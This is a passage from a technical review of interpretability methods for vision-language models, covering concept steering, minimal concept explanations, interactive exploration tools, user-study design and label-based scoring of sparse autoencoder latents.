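v = average of (activation with the concept − activation without it)

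For objects, the second image was an edited copy of the first with the object removed. No such pairs exist for emotions or abstract ideas, so the researchers compared different pictures, such as pictures of peace and war. The resulting vectors may therefore also encode differences in scenery.

They added v to the activation once (α = 1), so the size of the change matched the average difference between real images. GPT-4o judged whether the concept appeared in the new text. The table gives the success rate at each model's best layer, averaged over the six models. The last column shows the lowest and highest faithfulness ratios among the models.

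| Kind of concept | Example | Success rate | Faithfulness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | cat | 58.7% | 0.88–0.98 |
| Visual style | cartoon | 25.7% | 0.85–0.97 |
| Emotion | disgust | 75.4% | 0.85–0.94 |
| Abstract idea | justice | 25.3% | 0.78–0.88 |

The success rates are somewhat inflated. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours high values, and GPT-4o could also count a success when the new text only kept a concept already in the original.

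The faithfulness ratio compares the vector's effect with the effect of a real visual difference:

ratio = (logit after adding v − logit without the concept) / (logit with the concept − logit without it)

The ratio divides the change in a concept's logit from adding its vector by the change from using a photo that contains the concept, with each change summed over many image pairs. For example, if the logit of "dog" is 4 for a photo without a dog, 14 for the same photo with one, and 13 after adding the vector to the first photo, the ratio for that pair is (13 − 4)/(14 − 4) = 0.9. Deng and colleagues interpret values near 1 as evidence that the vectors represent the concepts and are not arbitrary directions that happen to change the output.

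A high ratio can be uninformative. At the last layer, leaving normalisation aside, the logit is a dot product with the activation. Adding the average activation difference between the two kinds of image therefore changes the average logit by exactly the average real difference, so the ratio is 1 if the researcher computes and tests the vector on the same image pairs. A high ratio is informative only if the researcher adds the vector well before the last layer or tests it on new images. The ratio can also be high when the text hardly changes. For abstract ideas, Qwen3-VL-32B had a ratio of 0.88 but a success rate of 16%.

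Deng and colleagues tested whether the vectors for objects were necessary by subtracting them. The models then mentioned the objects much less often, especially after edits in deeper layers. Yet the measured signal for the missing word rose by a factor of a million or more. The researchers suggest that the models compensate by attending more to the image, but acknowledge inferring this from the models' behaviour.

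A simpler possible explanation is that the edit raised other words' logits too. The signal is e^(new logit) / e^(old logit) for the object's word, which ignores how other words changed. If the edit raised every logit by 15, this ratio would be about 3.3 million, yet every word's probability would stay the same. The change in probability, or in the gap between the word's logit and its rivals', would show whether the edit made the model more likely to name the object.

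In a geometry test, too, the effect of a concept depended on which output was measured. A vector for auxiliary lines, extra lines drawn to help solve a problem, raised the logits of words such as "parallel" but not of action words such as "connect", and it barely improved the models' answers. A concept can influence how a model describes a diagram without helping it solve the problem.

### The smallest sets that keep or flip an answer

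Testing concepts one at a time fails when two of them can stand in for each other, as "fur" and "snout" did above. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction whatever happens to the other concepts. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal can change the prediction while all other concepts stay. A set is minimal if no concept can be dropped from it without losing this property, so one prediction can have several explanations of different sizes.

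In the example, {fur} and {snout} are both abductive explanations, and {fur, snout} is the only contrastive one. The two kinds are linked because changing the answer requires removing at least one concept from every set that could preserve it. One of the algorithms uses this link to find both kinds together.

Checking a set exhaustively is impossible with the 150 to 300 concepts in the study, because the number of combinations doubles with every concept. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring a deleted concept never turns a prediction away from the original answer, so that one run with every concept outside the set deleted is enough. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail. For example, the photo might also contain "whiskers", which adds 2 to the logit of "cat". With only "fur" left, "dog" has a logit of 3 and "cat" has 2, so the model predicts "dog". Restoring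 "whiskers" raises "cat" to 4 and changes the prediction, so {fur} passes the single-run check but is not sufficient.

Deleting a concept also raises a problem of geometry, because concept vectors overlap. In the earlier three-word example, with "dog" = (1, 0, 0), "puppy" = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "leash" = (0, 1, 0), there are several ways to delete "dog" from the photo's vector:

| Method | New vector | Dot product with "puppy" | Dot product with "leash" |
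|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Remove everything along "dog" | (0, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ortho | (0, 0.6, 1.07) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| SpLiCE, without the "dog" term | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |

Simple removal of "dog" also deletes "puppy". Ortho, which Canizales and colleagues introduced, makes the smallest change that brings the dot product with "dog" to zero and keeps the dot products with the other concepts the same. Here that requires adding a large component that the photo never had. SpLiCE replaces the vector with a weighted sum of concepts and drops "dog" from it, but the replacement changes the vector even when nothing is dropped. In the study's VGG19 classifiers, the replacement alone often changed the prediction, so the researchers did not use SpLiCE for them. They also tested LEACE, which uses labelled images to find the smallest change that prevents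 any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

Canizales and colleagues tested ordinary image classifiers and CLIP on photographs and satellite images. They collected the explanations for all images with the same prediction, such as correctly classified deer. A single image could have thousands of explanations, but in each of the four main cases, at least one deletion method needed no more than five explanations to cover every image. Short explanations generally applied to more images than long ones. No deletion method was consistently best, so a concept's apparent importance can depend on the method.

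The sets can show that a model relies on the wrong things. "Harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction "ship" for some photographs, and "forest" alone preserved "deer". Other results make less sense, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were among the common explanations for CLIP on satellite images of annual crops. A set can pass the formal test even if its names are wrong. Here, CLIP might respond to some visual pattern that happens to lie close to these words, or the concept vectors might be poor.

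Canizales and colleagues leave generative models to future work. An answer of several words has no single prediction to preserve, and deleting a concept can change an early word, which can then change all the words after it.

### Controls

The following checks help to separate the effect of a concept from the general disturbance that any edit causes.

- Edit a random latent with equal strength. The change to the activation should be equally large, which for clamping means matching |α − zₖ| · ‖dₖ‖ and not just α. For ablation, the random latent must be active on the image, since setting an inactive one to zero changes nothing. This may partly explain why random deletions had so little effect in the experiments of Joseph and colleagues. Kaneko and colleagues instead compare edits that shift the output probabilities equally.

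- Run the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction but no edit. Any change in the answer then comes from the reconstruction.

- Try several strengths. A real effect should usually grow over some range before the text breaks down. When Deng and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 1, the success rate improved. At α = 5, it collapsed in the last layers, although the text's measured similarity to the concept kept rising. A similarity score alone would have made the broken text look like the best result.

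- Check unrelated content. Deleting "knife" should leave the strawberries in the description, and a fair test includes questions that have nothing to do with knives. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers latents to make models decline questions they can't answer from the image, also considers whether they still answer the others correctly. Without that check, a model that declined everything would look like a success.

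- Keep activations within their normal range. The studies above clamped latents to 50, 100 and 150, but such numbers mean little without the values that the same latents reach on real images. A researcher can record the highest natural value and start below it. The length of the whole activation needs checking as well, because several moderate edits can add up to an extreme one. If an effect appears only beyond the normal range, it shows what the model can be forced to write and is poor evidence about why it wrote "dog".

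## Interactive tools for exploring concepts

Ablating a latent takes a few lines of code, but someone has to choose which ones to ablate from a dictionary that may contain tens of thousands. With an interactive tool, a user can pick a word in the model's answer, look at the latents that contributed to it, ablate some and read the new answer, all on one screen. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation interactive when the user's actions change which model or explanation the system shows, compares or tests.

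### What a person adds

A person first chooses which word of the output to explain. If a model writes "An elderly man is sitting in a garden" about a man who is standing, the word to explain is "sitting", and most latents active on the photo are unrelated to it. The person can also merge latents, such as "pug" and "poodle" when explaining "dog", though not when explaining "pug". By looking through images that activate a latent less strongly, they can reject a name for it that is too narrow. They can also guess which edit to try first, such as deleting "chair" rather than "garden" to explain "sitting".

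Users make these judgements with knowledge of the world that the dictionary lacks. The judgements can also mislead, because the same knowledge that leads a user to think of "chair" makes "chair" sound convincing as an explanation.

### From 32,768 latents to one group

*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that covers this whole process for generative vision-language models. It applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's vision encoder, expanding each image patch's vector of 1,024 numbers into 32,768 latents. The researchers trained autoencoders at six depths. Latents from early layers matched colours and simple textures, those from middle layers matched objects, and those from late layers matched whole scenes. For their case studies, the researchers used layer 18 (of layers 0 to 23) because its latents matched objects well.

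These latents describe the picture, so the tool has to link them to the words that the language model writes. It does this with attention, the weights that determine how much each text token draws on each patch. The tool averages these weights over all layers and attention heads and computes

score of latent k for word t = Σ A(t, p) · h(p, k), summed over all patches p

where A(t, p) is the attention from word t to patch p, and h(p, k) is the strength of latent k on that patch. Suppose a photo has four patches. A "grass" latent has a strength of 0.6 on three of them, and a "dog" latent has a strength of 1.2 on the fourth. A plain average puts "grass" first, with 0.45 against 0.30. If the word "dog" gives 70% of its attention to the fourth patch and 10% to each of the others, "dog" scores 0.84 and "grass" 0.18.

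A high score means that a latent was active where the language model attended, which doesn't prove that the model used it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *ConceptViz* that researchers still disagree about whether attention weights provide reliable explanations. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture how the language model transforms the image tokens after receiving them.

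The next step is a heatmap with a row for each text token and a column for each latent. The tool takes the 20 highest-scoring latents for each token and combines the lists, so a ten-token answer gives between 20 and 200 columns. Before arranging the columns, it removes the top 2% of latents by average strength and by how often they are active, since these often mix unrelated concepts. Removing them makes the heatmap easier to read, but it could hide a common concept that did affect the answer. The tool then places latents next to each other if their scores rise and fall on the same tokens.

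Deleting a whole group of latents reduces the chance that related latents still carry the concept. In one example, the model described an underwater picture, and the heatmap showed four groups of latents that corresponded to four topics in the caption. Deleting each group removed its own topic and left the rest of the caption unchanged. This is good evidence that each group affected its own topic for that picture, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to remove the matching topic every time. However, Lim and colleagues compare the edited runs with the original output and do not report how the autoencoder's reconstruction alone changes the caption.

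### Three cases from LLaVA-Next-8B

Lim and colleagues used the tool to investigate three answers by LLaVA-Next-8B. The first two answers were about pictures from MMVP, a collection of image pairs that CLIP represents similarly despite visible differences.

In the first case, a gloved hand was holding a cup. Asked whether the cup was on a surface or on a hand, the model answered that it was on a surface. The model had attended to the hand, and latents for gloves were active. Lim and colleagues suspected that the model did not connect the visual concept "gloves" with the word "hand". When they changed the second option to "on a hand with a mitten", the model answered correctly.

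The reworded question also hints at the answer, since few people would mention a mitten unless the picture showed one. Every picture in MMVP has a similar-looking partner, so this is simple to check. If the model also chose the mitten for a partner picture of a cup on a table, the hint would explain the correction. Deleting the glove latents after rewording the question would show whether the corrected answer depended on them. The published case includes neither test, so the missing link between "gloves" and "hand" remains a hypothesis.

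In the second case, an elderly person was standing with a walker, but the model said the person was sitting. Although it had attended to the walker, the active latents included ones for chairs, wheelchairs and sitting. When the researchers deleted these latents, the answer changed to "standing". This is the most convincing of the three cases because the edit targeted a specific suspected cause and changed the answer as expected.

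It took two rounds of deletion, however. The first may have left other latents that carried the same concept, as Lim and colleagues suggest in saying that a longer list per token could reduce the number of rounds. But the second round also increased the total disturbance, and the question had only two plausible answers. Deleting equally strong groups of unrelated latents would help distinguish these explanations.

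For the third case, the researchers used the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. The model described a duck, although latents for rabbits were also active. When the researchers deleted the duck latents and strengthened the rabbit latents, the model described a rabbit. The activations therefore contained information missing from the first answer. Because the researchers made both edits together, the result doesn't show whether deleting the duck latents alone would have been enough. It also doesn't explain why the model first described a duck.

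Three chosen cases can show that a tool sometimes leads to a useful hypothesis, but Lim and colleagues don't report how many errors they examined, so readers can't tell how common each kind of error is or how often the tool fails to produce one. The main text and appendix contain no user study, so there is also no evidence that people other than the developers would reach the same conclusions.

### Searching a whole model

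VisualScratchpad is most useful when the user already has a puzzling answer. Labarta and colleagues describe SemanticLens, which also lets users explore a model before they have such an answer. It displays a layer's components as points on a map, with similar ones close together, and users can search the map in ordinary language. For instance, a search for "watermark" may show that an image classifier has learned to detect watermarks, which would be a warning sign if they were common in one class.

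A search for "pasta" in the classifier ResNet50 returned components labelled "carbonara", with a similarity of 1.00, and "dough", with 0.74. The 1.00 probably means the best match in that layer rather than a perfect one, since the system also returns the lowest and highest scores to rescale the results. If so, even a search for something the model never learned would return a component with a score of 1.00. A user therefore has to look at the component's images before concluding that the model has the concept.

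For a single prediction, SemanticLens ranks components by their estimated contribution to the output, which is closer to the question than ranking them by attention. The user can then change a component's activation a to

a′ = a(1 + m), with m between −1 and 1

Setting m to −1 removes the component, and setting m to 1 doubles its activation. Because the edit scales the existing activation, it can't insert a concept that is absent from the image, and it avoids the very large values used in some clamping experiments.

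The main example used WhyLesionCLIP, a contrastive model for skin lesions. The model misclassified a picture of a melanoma after the word "regular" was added to it. The component that contributed most responded to text in images, and setting it to zero restored the answer "melanoma". The cause is clearer than in the walker case because someone had added the word to the picture. But this is again only one example, and the output is a classification rather than free text.

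X-SYS is a general design for such systems. It separates slow work, such as collecting example images for every component, from the searches and edits that a user makes live. Labarta and colleagues cite research showing that delays of more than about a second interrupt people's thinking. They also want systems to record which model, data and settings produced each explanation. Such a record could also show how many edits a user tried before one worked. The team has not tested whether SemanticLens improves users' understanding and leaves this to future work.

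ConceptViz, one of two better-known tools that work with text, helps users find and test latents in the language model Gemma 2. In one example, a user found a latent that seemed to represent heroes. It responded to Harry Potter and similar characters but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, a hero of Chinese legend, so the user narrowed its label to characters from entertainment franchises. Twelve students who already knew about sparse autoencoders gave the tool average ratings between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5 on ten questions, but they had no other tool to compare it with. Li and colleagues, who built ConceptViz, leave multimodal models to future work.

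Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing the latents of many models. Its featured releases still centre on language models such as Gemma and Qwen. An April update, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), added tools for a small Qwen model and for a model trained only on Python code. As of mid-October 2026, no post title on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, had announced support for vision-language models.

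Researchers have instead published separate websites for their own vision-language dictionaries. Papadimitriou and colleagues released interactive demonstrations for the contrastive models they studied. Liao and colleagues' website lets users search the descriptions of latents by keyword, then shows the image regions and text tokens that activate each one, so they can check whether the two match.

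### Tuning a stand-in for the model

*InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), an older tool, shows what can go wrong when users can improve an explanation. It explains Q2L, an image classifier that can assign several labels to one picture. It uses a version of CLIP adapted to image regions to measure how strongly each of 584 named concepts is present. For each class, it then trains a linear model, called a surrogate, to reproduce Q2L's predictions from these measurements, and the surrogate's weights serve as the explanation. For "person", the most influential concepts were "trouser", "hair" and "helmet".

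Users could click to raise or lower the influence of a concept, and the system retrained the surrogate within the new limits. In the user study, ten computer science students had to make the surrogate more accurate than Q2L on bicycles and then on television monitors. All of them succeeded, taking an average of seven minutes for bicycles and four for monitors. The study did not compare the system with another tool.

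The students improved the surrogate without changing Q2L. A surrogate explains a classifier only as far as it reproduces the classifier's behaviour, including its mistakes. If a user lowers the weight of "bookcase" because bookcases should not matter for television monitors, the surrogate may become more accurate, but its weights no longer show whether Q2L relies on bookcases. Even before tuning, the surrogate's average precision for "dog" was 90.7%, compared with 99.9% for Q2L, so the named concepts did not fully capture how Q2L recognised dogs.

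Nine of the study's ten participants opened the detailed view to check what a concept meant. One could not tell what "set of instruments" referred to, and another checked whether remote controls appeared mainly alongside televisions. This suggests that most users will check what a concept's name refers to if the interface makes it easy.

### When the user is still defining the concept

Searching for a concept assumes that the user knows what it means, which is reasonable for "wheelchair" but less so for "unsafe" or "healthy food". For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content moderation experts, found that they refine such concepts by looking for borderline images, and built a system that supplies these images. The system first proposes subconcepts for the user to include or exclude, such as fresh fruit and fried fast food. It then shows a batch of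 images that are borderline for the same reason, such as salads with creamy dressing. The user labels them and can add comments, and a language model proposes new definitions. The system keeps the definition that best reproduces all the user's labels so far.

Nine people without professional moderation experience each used this system for one concept and searched for borderline images manually for another. The 18 sessions lasted about 90 minutes each. At the end of each session, the participant labelled 200 new images, and the researchers measured how well a model given the participant's definition reproduced those labels. The table shows the average F1 scores. Automatic expansion means that a language model elaborated the description without the user's help.

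| Concept and system | Initial short description | Automatic expansion | User's final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading "paid to play" offers, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Misleading "paid to play" offers, manual search | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, manual search | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Participants' own definitions beat automatic expansion in all four rows, though only slightly in the last. The comparison between the two systems is less reliable because, with nine participants, each system had only four or five people per concept. On healthy food, the people who searched manually also happened to hold views the model already matched well, so they had little room to improve. Participants reported less effort (3.1 against 4.7 on the survey's scale) and less stress (1.7 against 3.0) with Agile Deliberation.

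A fixed collection of labelled images could not have tested this, because the right label depends on what the user comes to mean by the concept. A person who had settled on a meaning for "healthy food" with one system also could not define it afresh with a second. Agile Deliberation creates a classifier rather than explaining an existing model, but its method would also suit users who are naming latents. For example, a walker is a borderline case for a latent called "chair", and seeing such cases early could keep the user from choosing too broad a name.

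### A controlled comparison

In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) provide the best controlled evidence that interaction helps, although their tool examines written explanations rather than a model's activations. They first interviewed nine people who work on AI: five research scientists at large technology companies, two doctoral students and two professors. All nine said automatic scores were becoming a popular way to judge explanations. They also said the scores were hard to interpret and large collections were hard to check, and one said that in practice people read only a sample.

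ExCritique displays thousands of questions about images on a map and shows the distributions of three scores. Two are the visual fidelity and contrastiveness scores of He and colleagues. The third, concept attribution, is the share of question-relevant visual concepts that the explanation mentions, so it can reveal omissions. A user might select wrong answers with high contrastiveness and low visual fidelity, then open one to see how the system calculated its scores.

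Sixteen people with machine learning experience, 12 of them doctoral students, used ExCritique and a spreadsheet-style interface for ten minutes each to find as many faulty explanations or questionable scores as possible. Both interfaces contained the same types of information, but only ExCritique had linked views and interactive filters. The interface order and the dataset varied between participants.

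| Measure | ExCritique | Spreadsheet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of examples flagged | 2.44 | 1.69 | 0.04 |
| Average number of examples opened | 6.25 | 5.56 | 0.31 |
| Understanding of explanation quality, median out of 7 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.015 |
| Understanding of the automatic scores, median out of 7 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.011 |
| Trust in the automatic scores | – | – | 0.25 |

Participants flagged 44% more examples with ExCritique than with the spreadsheet, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.04 to 1.47 examples. Ratings of efficiency and score transparency did not differ significantly, and the spreadsheet had a slightly higher average usability score. Hossain and colleagues expect ExCritique's advantage to grow with practice, but the ten-minute task was too short to test this.

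More importantly, nobody independently checked the flagged examples, so an interface that encouraged false alarms would also have raised the count. Some complaints were well founded, however. Five participants noticed that contrastiveness can fail because it hides the possible answers before scoring an explanation. In a question about the colour of a shirt, hiding the colour words left almost nothing to score. In another example, an explanation received full marks for concept attribution because it mentioned a cow and a sheep, although the model had got the relationship between them wrong. Users cannot find such faults from the score alone, and the interface was meant to make it easier to examine how the score was reached.

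### Separating understanding from a convincing story

User studies in this field are usually small. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization*, a January 2026 survey, found that 25 of the 48 papers it reviewed included a user evaluation, with a median of 12 participants. Almost all of these evaluations combined observation, an interview and a questionnaire. Such studies can show that people like a tool and can use it, but none of the user studies above tested whether participants' explanations of a model were correct.

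Interactive tools make it easy to find an explanation that seems to fit. A search nearly always returns something, the latents come with plausible names, and the user can keep trying edits until one works. Suppose deleting an irrelevant group of latents flips a two-choice answer 5% of the time. If the user tries 20 such groups, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one flips the answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A user who stops there will have an experiment that appears to confirm the wrong explanation, and so no reason to look further.

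A better test is to have users predict what the model will do. *DisParQ* (2026) did this for concepts in vision models. Its 120 participants saw images illustrating one concept and a new picture with four marked regions. They had to choose the region where the model located the concept, or answer "None of the above". The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high with DisParQ's concepts as with those of PIP-Net, an earlier method, and 2.1 times as high as with those of CFM. This test measures whether people understand what a concept refers to, but not whether they know how it affects an output.

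Participants could investigate one wrong answer with a tool such as VisualScratchpad, write down their explanation, and then predict the model's answers to new pictures. The new pictures would have to be ones for which rival explanations predict different answers. In the walker case, one explanation is that the model mistakes the walker for a chair, and another is that it associates elderly people with sitting.

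| New picture | Predicted answer if the walker is the cause | Predicted answer if age is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly person standing with a walker | Sitting | Sitting |
| Elderly person standing without a walker | Standing | Sitting |
| Young person standing with a walker | Sitting | Standing |

The first picture is too similar to the original to distinguish the explanations, so a study that used only such pictures would give both the same score. Researchers should compare the predictions with the model's actual answers, even when those answers are wrong.

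The study would need three groups. The first would use the full tool. The second would see only the model's answers, but could edit the picture and reword the question. This comparison is essential because people can learn a lot about a model without seeing its latents. The third would use the same interface as the first, but with latents chosen at random from those active on the picture. If the third group were as confident as the first but predicted no better than the second, the interface would be making people more confident without helping them understand the model.

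Such a study would have to be larger than usual. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 60% to 70%, it would need about 360 independent predictions per group. If each person makes 20 predictions, each group needs at least 18 people, and more in practice because predictions by the same person are correlated.

A participant who understands the model's behaviour but misunderstands its latents could still make good predictions. Participants should therefore also predict the effect of an edit on a picture they have not investigated, such as whether deleting the "chair" group will change the answer. Some pictures should contain a planted cause, like the word added to the melanoma picture, so that the researchers know the correct explanation in advance.

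## Scoring concepts on labelled image collections

User studies take time, and most are too small to compare many methods. A static evaluation takes less work because it compares concepts with labels that people have already attached to a fixed collection of images. The researcher runs the images through the model without generating text, records which latents are active on each image, and checks the record against the labels. Scoring a thousand latents takes little more work than scoring one, and research groups that use the same images and the same formula get comparable scores.

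| Collection | What the labels record | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One class per picture, usually out of 1,000 | golden retriever |
| COCO | Which of 80 kinds of object a scene contains | dog, umbrella, sports ball |
| CUB | The species of a bird and 312 attributes of its parts | striped breast, cone-shaped bill |

These tests can only check for concepts that the labels cover. ImageNet's labels can be used to check whether a latent responds to golden retrievers, but not whether it responds to their long hair. COCO's 80 categories don't include leashes, so they can't be used to check whether a latent responds to leashes.

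### Choosing a score

Suppose a neuron is active on photographs of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use this example to show how a score can favour the wrong name. Precision is the share of activating images that fit the name, and it gives "animal" full marks. Recall is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron, and it gives "dog" full marks. Only "pet" does well on both. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

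F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is 1 for "pet", 0.80 for "dog" and 0.67 for "animal". Showing people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether a name fits measures only precision, so it can't reveal that a name is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting the labels of concepts that fitted a neuron well. They removed half of the labels at random, which made the concept too narrow, or added random labels until there were twice as many, which made it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table shows the share of neurons for which it did, averaged over vision and language models. (The paper uses the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because it treats the label as the prediction.)

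| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Accuracy does badly because most concepts are rare. If 1% of images show a leash, a latent that is never active still matches the leash label on 99% of images. Five scores passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity and two scores related to F1.

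The last row matters because many researchers save money by scoring a sample in which half of the images activate the latent. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of images, and its name fits all of those and 5% of the rest. The name's F1 would be 0.98 on such a sample but 0.29 on the whole collection.

### Matching latents to labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors that two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, produce for CUB and COCO images. They count a latent as active on an image if its value is above zero. The simplest match for an attribute is the latent with the highest F1, but this works poorly if the dictionary has split the attribute over several latents, so the researchers combine up to three.

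Take six images, the first four of which show a striped breast:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped breast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Latent A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Latent B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |

The procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, is greedy, meaning that it takes the best latent at each step and never revises the choice. It ranks latents by a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight, since a latent that covers only part of an attribute can still be useful if it makes few mistakes:

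F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Latent A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.63, so the procedure selects A first. It then removes images 1 and 2, which A already covers, and adds B, the latent that best matches the remaining images, 3 and 4. Together the two latents cover all four striped birds but wrongly include image 6, so precision is 4/5, recall is 1 and F1 rises to 0.89. The procedure stops when another latent no longer raises F1, or when it reaches the limit of three latents.

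Crossing off the covered images keeps the procedure from choosing duplicates. If a latent D were active on the same images as A, a plain ranking by F1 would choose A and D, and the score would stay at 0.67. In one COCO dictionary with 256 latents, the ten best latents by plain ranking scored 0.08 above an untrained baseline, while the greedy procedure reached 0.34.

The MATCHScore is the average F1 over all attributes. (The printed formula joins the latents with "and", which would give A and B a score of zero, but the algorithm uses "or".) A wide dictionary has an unfair advantage because it is more likely to contain a good match by chance. Suppose an attribute appears in 3 of 10 images, and each untrained latent is active on 3 images at random. Each latent then has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the attribute perfectly. With 128 latents, the chance of at least one perfect match is 66%, and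 with 4,096 it is practically certain. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

### Changing one attribute

A latent can match a label without responding to the labelled thing. In one dictionary, the latent that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four pictures of tennis, one of which had no visible ball. Testing whether the latent responds to the ball or the tennis court requires two pictures that differ only in whether a ball is present.

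Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with an image editor. In synCUB, which has 2,933 pairs, the edit changes one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and is meant to leave the rest of the bird, its pose and the background unchanged. In synCOCO, which has 2,534 pairs, the edit removes one kind of object from a scene. The researchers did not add objects because the results would often have looked implausible.

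They then check whether the matched latents switch on or off. For each pair, let

δ = (1 if any matched latent is active after the edit, otherwise 0) − (the same before the edit)

Δadd is the average of δ for the latents matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and Δrem is the average for those matched to the attribute that it removes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

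Suppose 100 edits change a solid breast to a spotted one. The "spotted" latents switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so Δadd = 0.55. The "solid" latents switch off in 50 and on in 10, so Δrem = −0.40. The TAPAScore is 0.95, out of a possible 2. On synCOCO the edits add nothing, so Δadd is set to zero and the maximum score is 1. Scores on the two collections are therefore not directly comparable.

The test also requires latents for other attributes to stay unchanged. On average, the latents matched to an untouched attribute switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The synCUB rate is high for an edit that should change a single attribute, though Klotz and colleagues consider both rates low. Shared latents may explain some of the switching, since "yellow head" and "yellow throat" can both depend on a latent for yellow. Faulty edits may also contribute, because the researchers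 checked every synCOCO pair by hand but only the synCUB pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck, they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged synCUB pairs.

### Trained, untrained and wider dictionaries

A useful score should at least distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues tested three existing measures, and none did this on both CUB and COCO. The MonoSemanticity score, averaged over the dictionary, hardly changed. FMS, which uses a predictor trained to link latents to attributes, failed on CUB but not on COCO. CKNNA, which measures whether images that are close together in the model's space remain close in the autoencoder's, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. MATCHScore was clearly lower for the untrained autoencoder, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. Pach and colleagues designed the MonoSemanticity score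 for single latents, so averaging it over the dictionary is a somewhat harsh test.

The researchers then varied the size of the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 latents. The table gives the results for CLIP.

| Collection and type | Match with labels, as size grows | TAPAScore, as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Follows the match closely |
| CUB, Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows the match closely |
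| CUB, TopK | Rises to 2,048 | Best at a small size, then falls sharply |
| CUB, JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Roughly stable |
| COCO, BatchTopK and TopK | Rises, levelling off at 512 to 1,024 | Falls beyond that size |
| COCO, Matryoshka | Stable or still rising at large sizes | Rises to 2,048, but lower than the others |
| COCO, JumpReLU | Rises, levelling off near 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |

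Wider dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably when the labelled thing changed. On synCOCO, the match with labels did not predict TAPAScore when the greedy procedure chose the latents, and when there was one latent per label, a better match went with a lower TAPAScore. A researcher who reported only the match would therefore have recommended a dictionary that responded less reliably.

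Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but this advice is less well supported than the finding behind it. With DINOv2 the decline at large sizes was milder, and on synCUB the Matryoshka type kept improving. On CUB, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders also reconstructed new images worse as they grew, which suggests that they had too few training images for their size. That can't explain the COCO results, where reconstruction kept improving. All these dictionaries are far smaller than the 131,072-latent ones that researchers have trained inside LLaVA-NeXT, so we can infer little from these results about the best size for those.

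Mistakes in the labels also lower the scores. Latents matched to "orange upperparts" were most active on orange birds, but in three of the top four images the orange was on the underside. Some birds with striped breasts had no "striped" label. "Purple underparts" was so rare in CUB that none of the top four images showed it. A low score can mean a poor latent, a poor label or too few examples, and the only way to tell which is to look at the images.

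### Baselines that are partly random

An untrained autoencoder is a weak baseline because no part of it has learned anything. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built stronger baselines by training autoencoders as usual but holding one part at or near its random starting values. They tested these on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In the table, "one-latent test" is the accuracy with which a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

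| BatchTopK autoencoder | Variance explained | One-latent test | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Concept vectors kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Concept vectors fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

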